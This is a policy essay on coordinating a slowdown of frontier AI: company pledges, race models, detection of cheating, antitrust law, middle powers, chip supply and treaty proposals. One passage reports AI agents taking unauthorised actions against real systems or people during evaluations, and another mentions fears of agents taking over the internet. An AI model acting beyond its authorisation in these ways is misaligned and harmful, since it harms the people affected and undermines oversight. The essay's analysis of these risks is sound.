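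METR used its access to Anthropic early on to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that their progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Readers know that evidence is missing and have to rely on METR's account of what it showed.

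METR measured progress only weeks after Amodei's essay, so its estimate does not show that pacing had failed. Companies did keep releasing new models, including Meta's Muse Wonder models in October and, as Help Net Security reported, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Amodei's definition of pacing allows releases as long as safety work keeps up, but the companies have not agreed on how to tell whether it has.

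The government delayed releases more visibly than any agreement between companies did. In June it suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, Fortune reports, and it later forced OpenAI to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6.

In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the overall pace of the frontier. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". In June his company, Anthropic, had said it would expect to pause if its rivals verifiably did. The company's position seems to have moved from a possible pause to a slower pace.

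Anthropic and OpenAI did act together on a narrower matter, the handling of dangerous discoveries. On 5 December they said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that unreleased models at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they withheld the methods, restricted access to the findings and promised new safeguards. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, but the statement did not announce a pause. Keeping a dangerous discovery secret is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than delaying a product, so this is weak evidence about whether the two could agree to slow down.

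### Why a company might go first

Amodei calls his explanation the "Race to the Top". A company adopts a safety practice and becomes known for it. Some job candidates choose the company for that reason, and Amodei asks them to tell the employers they turned down why. He says those employers then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He thinks this works best for the leading company, though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

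His evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and he has an interest in the conclusion. Altman's pledge fits this account, since it came on the same day as Anthropic's. But Altman had said a day earlier that OpenAI was considering slowing down, and the company was under heavy pressure over the Hugging Face incident.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) gives a different reason why a leader can be careful. In its model, teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of care from 0 to 1, which is also the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins. Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its care, and the highest score wins. If the winning AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e, or "enmity", measures how much a team minds losing. If it causes a disaster, everyone gets 0.

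Suppose everyone knows that the leader is 0.2 ahead of its only rival.

- If e is 1, the rival gets nothing from losing, even to a safe AI. The leader can then afford a care level of only 0.2. If it chose 0.25, the rival could overtake it with a care level just below 0.05, and a small chance of winning safely is better than nothing.
- If e is 0.5, the leader can afford 0.4. To overtake it, the rival would have to cut its own care below 0.2, and so would get less than 0.2. By losing it gets 0.4 × 0.5, which is 0.2.

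In general, the leader's level of care is its lead divided by e, the enmity between rivals, up to a maximum of 1. So a leader can be the first to take more care as long as it stays within this limit, and friendlier relations raise the limit. Extra teams tend to make the race more dangerous. So does extra information about capabilities, perhaps because a team that learns it is only just behind has the most to gain by cutting corners.

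That last result suggests that evaluators should report whether a company keeps its promises but say little about how far ahead it is. If so, Anthropic's redactions look more defensible, although they also make METR's conclusions harder for others to check.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) models a race in which developers can choose whether to sign a safety agreement. Those that sign promise to act safely and face a penalty if they don't, while the rest are free to do as they like. This arrangement produced good results for society across the short races modelled, whereas punishing every risky developer could discourage risks worth taking. Other developers or an institution can impose the penalty, but the White House accord has no penalty from either.

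### A pledge that binds only if a rival joins

The earlier prisoner's dilemma shows why the penalty matters. A and B each get 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Suppose these numbers are amounts, and A and B can sign a pledge to hold back that binds each only if the other signs too.

If B refuses, the pledge does not take effect and both get 2, whether or not A signs. If B signs, A gets 3 by signing and 2 by refusing. A should therefore sign whatever B does, and so should B.

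But B could sign and then race in secret. If A doesn't notice, B gets 4. If A finds out early enough, the pledge lapses, both race, and B gets 2 minus any penalty. With a chance p of detection and a penalty f, cheating is worth:

4(1 − p) + (2 − f)p = 4 − (2 + f)p

| Chance of detection | Cheating, no penalty | Cheating, penalty of 1 | Keeping the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.5 | 3.25 | 3 |
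| 40% | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 1.75 | 3 |

Without a penalty, the pledge holds only if the chance of detection is above a half. A penalty of 1 lowers that threshold to a third. So a pledge can hold with good enough checks, even if the only punishment is that the other side starts racing again.

A third developer, C, could still cause the pledge to fail. If C stays outside it and catches up while A and B hold back, A and B might each get only 1.5 from restraint, and both would do better to race. The pledge would have to include C, or lapse when C came close to catching up.

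*Coordinated Pausing* (Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, 2023) proposes a practical way for rival developers to slow down together. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. The developers investigate and reduce the danger, then resume once the model meets agreed safety thresholds. The pauses could rest on public pressure, a formal agreement, contracts with a shared auditor, or a law.

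This answers two of Anthropic's questions, since a failed test starts the pause and a safety threshold ends it. It would also have changed what happened in July if the Hugging Face breach had counted as a failed test. OpenAI paused its own training, but its rivals had no duty to act. Under the scheme, any rival with a similar model would have paused as well. Some probably had such a model, because Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed similar, less severe incidents of their own.

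### Checking compliance

Rivals would find it hard to verify a slowdown. Anthropic wrote in June that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, that the chips and data have many other uses, and that a company that cheated could take the lead. It cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that countries can verify difficult agreements, but noted that such verification systems took decades to build. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control.

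Amodei's reply is to embed evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. An evaluator who works in the building with access to internal systems should be much more likely to notice a secret training run than a rival watching from outside. In the example above, the chance of detection might rise from 25% to 75%, enough to make the pledge hold without a penalty.

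METR's work so far supports this only in part. Two METR staff and a researcher from another organisation had six days in total at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than their own. METR had far better access at Anthropic, but reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain about it. If people inside a company can't easily agree on how fast it is progressing, a limit on that pace will be hard to enforce. Evaluators could more easily check something they can count, such as the computing power a company uses for training.

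### Antitrust law

Even a pledge that everyone could verify might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that a joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output.

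The antitrust risk of a pause depends on its design. A company that pauses by itself faces little risk because it has made no agreement. A formal agreement to pause carries the most risk, and separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between. Notice to rivals, checks and penalties for cheating make a pause work, but they are also good evidence that the companies have an agreement.

Safety may not be an accepted defence either. American engineers once argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the possible harm is large and would fall mostly on people outside any deal. But a company's lawyers also have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. The banking alliance lost its largest American members even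 though no court had ruled against it.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). If a court accepted this argument, even the replies to Amodei's essay would be risky. Felstead's reasoning suggests that the case is weak as long as each company decides for itself.

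Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Felstead also favours guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors, which could lead to such guidance. The surest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds, because developers who stopped to comply with it would not be conspiring.

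Joint safety testing, information sharing and pooled resources could go ahead sooner, because none of them requires a company to hold back a product. Felstead's earlier *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) discusses all three, though Felstead thinks fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter them too.

### Investors

Anthropic and OpenAI have both filed confidentially to go public. Shareholders who bought in expecting rapid growth may not welcome a slowdown. Altman told Fortune in September that 2026 would be an "ill-advised moment" for OpenAI to list, and postponed the listing until 2027.

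Amodei argues that a coordinated slowdown would let American developers do the safety work without giving up a commercial advantage. They would not lose ground to one another, but each might still earn less than it would have by racing. They would also save money, because each company could sell a model for longer before paying to train the next. Nobody knows whether the savings would outweigh the lost earnings.

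Some observers read calls for a pause as advertising. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed to go public, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, only days before its June essay. A warning that a product is dangerously powerful can impress buyers, but it can also frighten investors and invite regulation, so the timing does not establish Anthropic's motive.

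### Developers outside the group

Only American companies signed the accord, and Anthropic itself warned in June that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Regulation could deal with holdouts in the United States. Amodei wrote in his September essay, quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, that regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". It would not cover foreign developers unless they sold their models in the United States.

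The length of a safe slowdown therefore depends on how far behind the outsiders are. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone can download, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December. American companies could use those three months for safety work without losing the lead, but Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, counted China's distance from the frontier among the facts that made Amodei's proposal workable, but the gap looks too short for the slowdown Amodei wants.

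### China

A longer slowdown would need China's agreement, and each side has reasons to distrust the other. Amodei fears that if American companies held back while China secretly carried on, China could gain geopolitical dominance. He also wants the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced technology to China while it seeks an agreement. The Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, replied that his proposal was an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance. Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

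Amodei's steps do not have to happen in order, so American companies could begin slowing down without China and stop doing so if China came too close to catching up. In the meantime, the two governments can cooperate on easier matters. In September, while Trump was hosting a Chinese state visit, the White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would not limit research, but it would help each government learn about accidents in the other country, and both would need that kind of information to carry out a joint slowdown.

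### Are the leaders shutting out competitors?

Critics across the political spectrum say the leading companies want rules because rules would protect them. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that accepting evaluators gives Anthropic an advantage only if the government forces its rivals to accept them too. It cites economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists", which refers to the illegal sellers and the preachers who both supported bans on alcohol sales, and suggests that Anthropic is playing both parts. AI Central reports that Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has made a similar accusation.

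In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition encourages companies to neglect safety. But he argues that Amodei's company is winning the race and should not be the one to set its pace.

Amodei can answer that he is asking for laws, which would take that decision out of his hands. In June he had already announced a legislative proposal on testing frontier models, and his November principles would bind Anthropic along with everyone else. A self-interested company can also be right about a danger, as DuPont was when it backed faster limits on CFCs while hoping to sell the replacements.

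The effect on competition depends on the rule. Requiring developers to host evaluators would be a small expense for a company like Anthropic but a large one for a start-up, so it would favour incumbents unless it applied only to developers of the most capable models. A limit on the speed of development only at the frontier would let smaller companies catch up. Critics are right to worry about a limit for everyone, because it would keep companies in their present ranking, with Anthropic at or near the top.

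They also doubt that the evaluators are independent. The American Conservative points out that METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and its public account of Anthropic's redactions did not help the company. The magazine makes a more troubling claim about another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. It reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years, although Anthropic's criteria say evaluators should not depend financially on the company they assess.

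Smaller developers have already faced rules that they did not help to write. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other large companies met officials at the White House to discuss how the government should handle new frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government kept the resulting framework private and that smaller developers complained. The secrecy made it hard for them to prepare to follow the rules.

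## What can countries without leading AI companies do together?

Foreign governments have even less influence over American AI policy than small American developers do. Anthropic extended access to Mythos, its most capable model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, in June 2026, the US government ordered it to cut off every foreign user. Washington later lifted the order, but in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) see it as a reminder of how much of the world depends on one government for frontier AI.

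Researchers often call these countries middle powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for places that host no frontier developer but have influence through their markets, regions or laws. France and Canada count even though they are home to Mistral and Cohere, because those companies train their models with less computing power than the leading developers use.

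### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023, and none produced a binding agreement.

| Summit | Who signed | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | The most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | To work towards shared thresholds for severe risks |
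| Paris, February 2025 | About 60, including China and India; the United States and Britain refused | AI should be inclusive and sustainable |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two international organisations, including the United States and China | AI should be trustworthy, and countries should share its benefits |

The number of signers tripled in 27 months, while the text moved away from catastrophic risk. A Bloomberg column in Mint notes that the organisers also dropped "safety" from the summit's name after Bletchley. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that the New Delhi declaration contained no concrete commitments, only voluntary projects such as pooling research. The United States and Britain both signed it, perhaps because it required so little of them.

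The AI summits achieved more through side agreements. At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and ten countries and the EU agreed to link the government institutes that test AI models.

### AI at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly adopted its first two resolutions on AI in 2024 without a vote. The United States led one, on safe and trustworthy AI, and China led the other, on helping poorer countries build AI skills. More than 120 states co-sponsored each, and neither text limited what developers could do.

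In December 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea won a vote on a resolution about military uses of AI by 159 to 2, with Russia and North Korea opposed and five states abstaining. The resolution mainly asked states for their views and was separate from the ones on autonomous weapons.

In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, again without a vote. But when it appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States called a vote and lost 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. In less than two years the United States had gone from leading the Assembly on AI to near isolation. Still, 72 of the 193 members did not take part in the vote, so the result is weaker evidence of enthusiasm for the panel than the ratio suggests.

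The panel can warn governments but has no power over developers. In September 2026 it said that current safeguards were "unravelling" (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, then proposed to the General Assembly an international framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Trump told the same meeting that the United States would accept no "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology (Global Times, 2026, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*). The votes created a source of scientific advice that the United States could not block, but they have not changed American policy.

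### The September 2026 call

On 21 September, the day before Trump's speech, Finland and Norway published a joint statement with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

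- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to trusted evaluation.
- UN members should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses a capability threshold.

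The statement stayed open for others to join. By late October, more than 30 political leaders had endorsed a call for an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). That call was probably the same statement with more signatories, although the signatories only asked states to explore the idea.

Sixteen states backed the first humanitarian statement on nuclear weapons, which led to a treaty five years later, so the 20 countries behind the AI statement are a respectable start. But the AI statement commits them to very little. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing, yet none of them promised to pass a law requiring it. Austria's 2014 pledge on nuclear weapons was stronger in this respect, because Austria said what it would do itself.

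The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) lists Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed, along with the United States and China. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, instead used his UN speech to promise leadership on a global AI agreement. He will have an opportunity to pursue one when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

### Making safety a condition of sale

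Countries could go beyond a statement by refusing to let companies sell models that have not passed agreed tests. In an article summarised by PYMNTS, Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr call on India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to require testing before release and independent audits across their combined markets. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly recommends that democracies block uncertified AI services at a digital border. The ozone treaty's limits on trade with non-members worked in much the same way.

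A hypothetical example shows why the countries would have to act together. Suppose testing and the resulting delay cost a developer 10% of its yearly revenue, and each country in the group supplies 4% of that revenue. If only one or two countries required the tests, the developer would leave those markets, because it would lose only 4% or 8% of its revenue. If three required them, it would accept the tests, because leaving would cost it 12%.

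The countries would suffer too if the developer left. If a year without the best models would hurt them more than the risks they want to avoid, the developer has little reason to believe their threat. Any member could also drop the rule to get new models sooner. In a group of three, losing one member would be enough to make the developer refuse the tests, but a larger group could survive losing some.

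Developers do sometimes stay away. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. But the EU is the main example of success, since most leading American developers signed the code of practice that helps them comply with its AI Act.

Few other middle powers have tried. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions, counting the EU as one. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. LaForge and Orr's coalition would therefore need new laws in nearly every member. India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil, four of the largest markets they have in mind, were not among the first to sign even the September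 statement.

Researchers also disagree about whether a rule in one market makes models safer elsewhere, and Schwab and colleagues describe both sides. Companies applied much of the EU's data-protection law worldwide because they had to rebuild their systems to comply, and running a second, weaker system made no sense. One argument is that AI is different because a company can sell the same model everywhere and provide the extra paperwork only in Europe. The opposing argument is that the EU code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so making a less safe version for other countries would be expensive.

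Both can be right, depending on the rule. Users everywhere benefit if a test leads a developer to remove a dangerous ability, but not if it only delays the European release. A rule that applied only to finished products would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened during testing. To prevent such accidents, a country would have to make sales depend on how the developer trains and tests its models.

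### Chips and the machines that make them

Some middle powers control parts of the chip supply chain that American developers cannot easily replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory they need. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writes that many steps in this supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, the goods that governments control to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

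The Netherlands and Japan used this position in 2023, when they restricted exports of chip-making machines to China. Because they acted under American pressure, the restrictions strengthened the American lead but gave the two countries little say over how the United States used it.

Nobody has yet used the same leverage against the United States. Forethought, a research group, discusses a deal in which allies keep supplying the United States with advanced chips and keep receiving its frontier models in return. It also considers letting allies disable American data centres if the United States broke the deal, though Washington would be very unlikely to accept this.

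The United States could retaliate against an embargo by withholding the California-made light sources that ASML's most advanced machines use. An embargo would also work slowly, since the chips already in American data centres would keep running. Even so, Winter-Levy and colleagues think a position in the supply chain is valuable in almost every future they consider, and most valuable in those where AI poses the greatest threat to middle powers.

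A deal of this kind would secure access to AI without making it safer. Belfield proposes tying the supply of chips to safety instead. An international agency would certify countries' AI rules, and only countries with certified rules could import the most advanced chips. He models this on nuclear inspections and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The plan would need American support because American companies design most of the chips.

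### Testing models together

Pooled testing takes much less courage than an embargo, and governments have already begun. The institutes linked after the Seoul summit have tested models together in several languages and compared ways of testing AI agents. Britain's institute, one of the largest, has found important problems. In July 2026 it disclosed 19 events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people.

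Small countries gain the most from sharing the work of testing frontier models. Few can afford a team able to do it, and a developer would rather deal with one set of tests than twenty. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, presented the country's safety institute as the practical work behind its signature on the September call.

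But the institutes depend on developers for access, and Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies they studied could act on their findings. The network has also dropped "safety" from its name, as the summits did, and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

Incident reporting is weaker still. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Chinese researchers and a colleague from Cambridge led the report, which recommends coordinated tests whose results other countries can compare and check. Finland and Norway asked for something similar, so China might join this kind of cooperation even though it did not sign their call.

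Belfield thinks the network could grow into an international AI agency. It would start by testing models, then agree on safeguards, check whether countries follow them and eventually inspect data centres. The early steps would give each government useful information even if the later ones never happened, so starting this way is better than making a promise that depends on an agency that doesn't exist yet.

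### Moving first

LaForge and Orr want middle powers to agree on a safety programme, including absolute limits for frontier AI, before the next summit in Geneva in June 2027. They expect this to encourage the United States and China to strengthen their own safeguards. The Mint column gives a reason not to wait for those two: each can use the other's progress as an excuse for not slowing down. American technology companies also need customers around the world to earn back the about $650 billion they were expecting to invest in AI in 2026.

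Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes the September call as a possible sign that middle powers are building the networks they need. Chatham House was more pessimistic in a March report (2026), which argued that the politics and economics of AI made coordination "close to impossible". It advised governments to prepare for an AI-driven crisis and plan what to do afterwards.

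The Hugging Face breach four months later was a small test of that advice. The signatories of the September call cited incidents of this kind, and such a statement would have been much harder to imagine in New Delhi. But the breach did not persuade the United States to accept international rules or the signatories to bind themselves. If Chatham House is right about crises, persuading them would take a worse one.

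### Building first

*Capability club*, an article from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), argues that middle powers should first secure their own access to advanced AI. The United States and China have about 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity. In 2024 they released 73 leading models, while all other countries released 13. A country that relies on either of them can lose access in a dispute, as the June order showed four months after the article appeared. It is also in a weak bargaining position when negotiating over safety.

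ECFR wants the EU to share computing centres and research with countries such as Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea, and leave regulation for later. It says most middle powers, including Japan and India, are uninterested in regulating AI together. Both countries were absent from the September call, which supports that claim. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) sets a more modest goal. It argues that middle powers can preserve a choice between suppliers by working together, although none can match the United States or China alone.

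The obvious difficulty is money. The EU plans to spend €20 billion on its largest AI computing centres. The policy analyst Anton Leicht estimates that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build a frontier model, according to Reed (2026). That is $125 billion a year, about a fifth of what American companies expected to invest in 2026. Leicht thinks they probably won't build one, because governments would have to borrow heavily for a project with no business case.

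It might not improve safety either. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, extra teams tended to increase the danger, and a successful club would add another. ECFR could reply that a government-backed developer doesn't need to race, but the developer would have to keep up with the leaders to give its members the independence they paid for.

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht draws a different conclusion from the same weakness. He thinks safety advocates in these countries should stop trying to influence American and Chinese developers and instead work on using AI well at home. Schools, hospitals and power grids need that work anyway, but it would not protect anyone from a dangerous model built abroad.

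### Starting with the United States and China

If the main danger is a superintelligent AI that nobody can control, rules that leave out those most likely to build it may achieve very little. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) therefore drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The two countries would be the first members of its executive council and could later admit others with power over AI development. Scher and colleagues expect nearly every other state to follow, because of the two countries' influence and the threat of sanctions.

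The treaty would limit how much computation developers use to train a model, measured in FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

Some models available in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, already exceeded the upper limit. To enforce the limits, members would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Running at half their top speed, 16 of these chips would take about two years to reach the upper limit, so cheating with a small hidden cluster would be slow.

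The treaty would also ban some research, because its limits on computation would last only if methods stopped improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² FLOP, which the treaty would allow without approval, could produce a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. Critics can fairly object that governments would find a research ban much harder to verify than a count of chips.

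Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist, so they propose reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. The US and Chinese governments have not gone far beyond their September steps towards a hotline. In November Trump and Xi met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, but they agreed on nothing significant, according to The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026).

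Even this approach needs the middle powers eventually. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea would also have to help control the supply of chips. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Finke assumes a broader start, with China and all NATO members, and considers how such a treaty would end. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. Members could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took.

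### Dependence and time

Middle powers can demand more if they would lose less by going without American models. Winter-Levy and colleagues call the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best freely downloadable model was three months behind in December 2026, which suggests that the premium is small. If so, a coalition could turn away a developer that refused its tests without losing much. But its members would then probably use Chinese models that anyone can download and modify, and tests at the border would do little to control those.

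If the gap grows, a few American companies will have most of the dangerous capabilities, and a rule that binds them will cover most of the risk. Losing access to their models will also hurt a country much more. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* argues that American companies and officials may restrict foreign access anyway, because rivals can copy a model by training on its answers, criminals can misuse it, and there may not be enough computing power to serve everyone. A country that expects to lose access whatever it does has less to fear if it demands tests, but it also has less to bargain with.

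The other disagreement is about how much time remains. Countries signed the landmine treaty 14 months after Canada's invitation, and the Montreal Protocol came two and a half years after the Vienna Convention. The EU took more than five years from proposing its AI Act to gaining the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. Building a frontier model from scratch would also take years. The Geneva summit falls nine months after Dario Amodei warned that AI agents might take over the internet within 6–12 months.

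If he is roughly right, a coalition that waits to build its own models will be too late, and so will most new treaties. Testing institutes already exist and could share results before Geneva without new laws. The EU could enforce its existing rules, and other countries could require the same tests before their governments buy a model. If progress is slower, ECFR's plan looks better, and middle powers would have time to persuade India and Japan to join.
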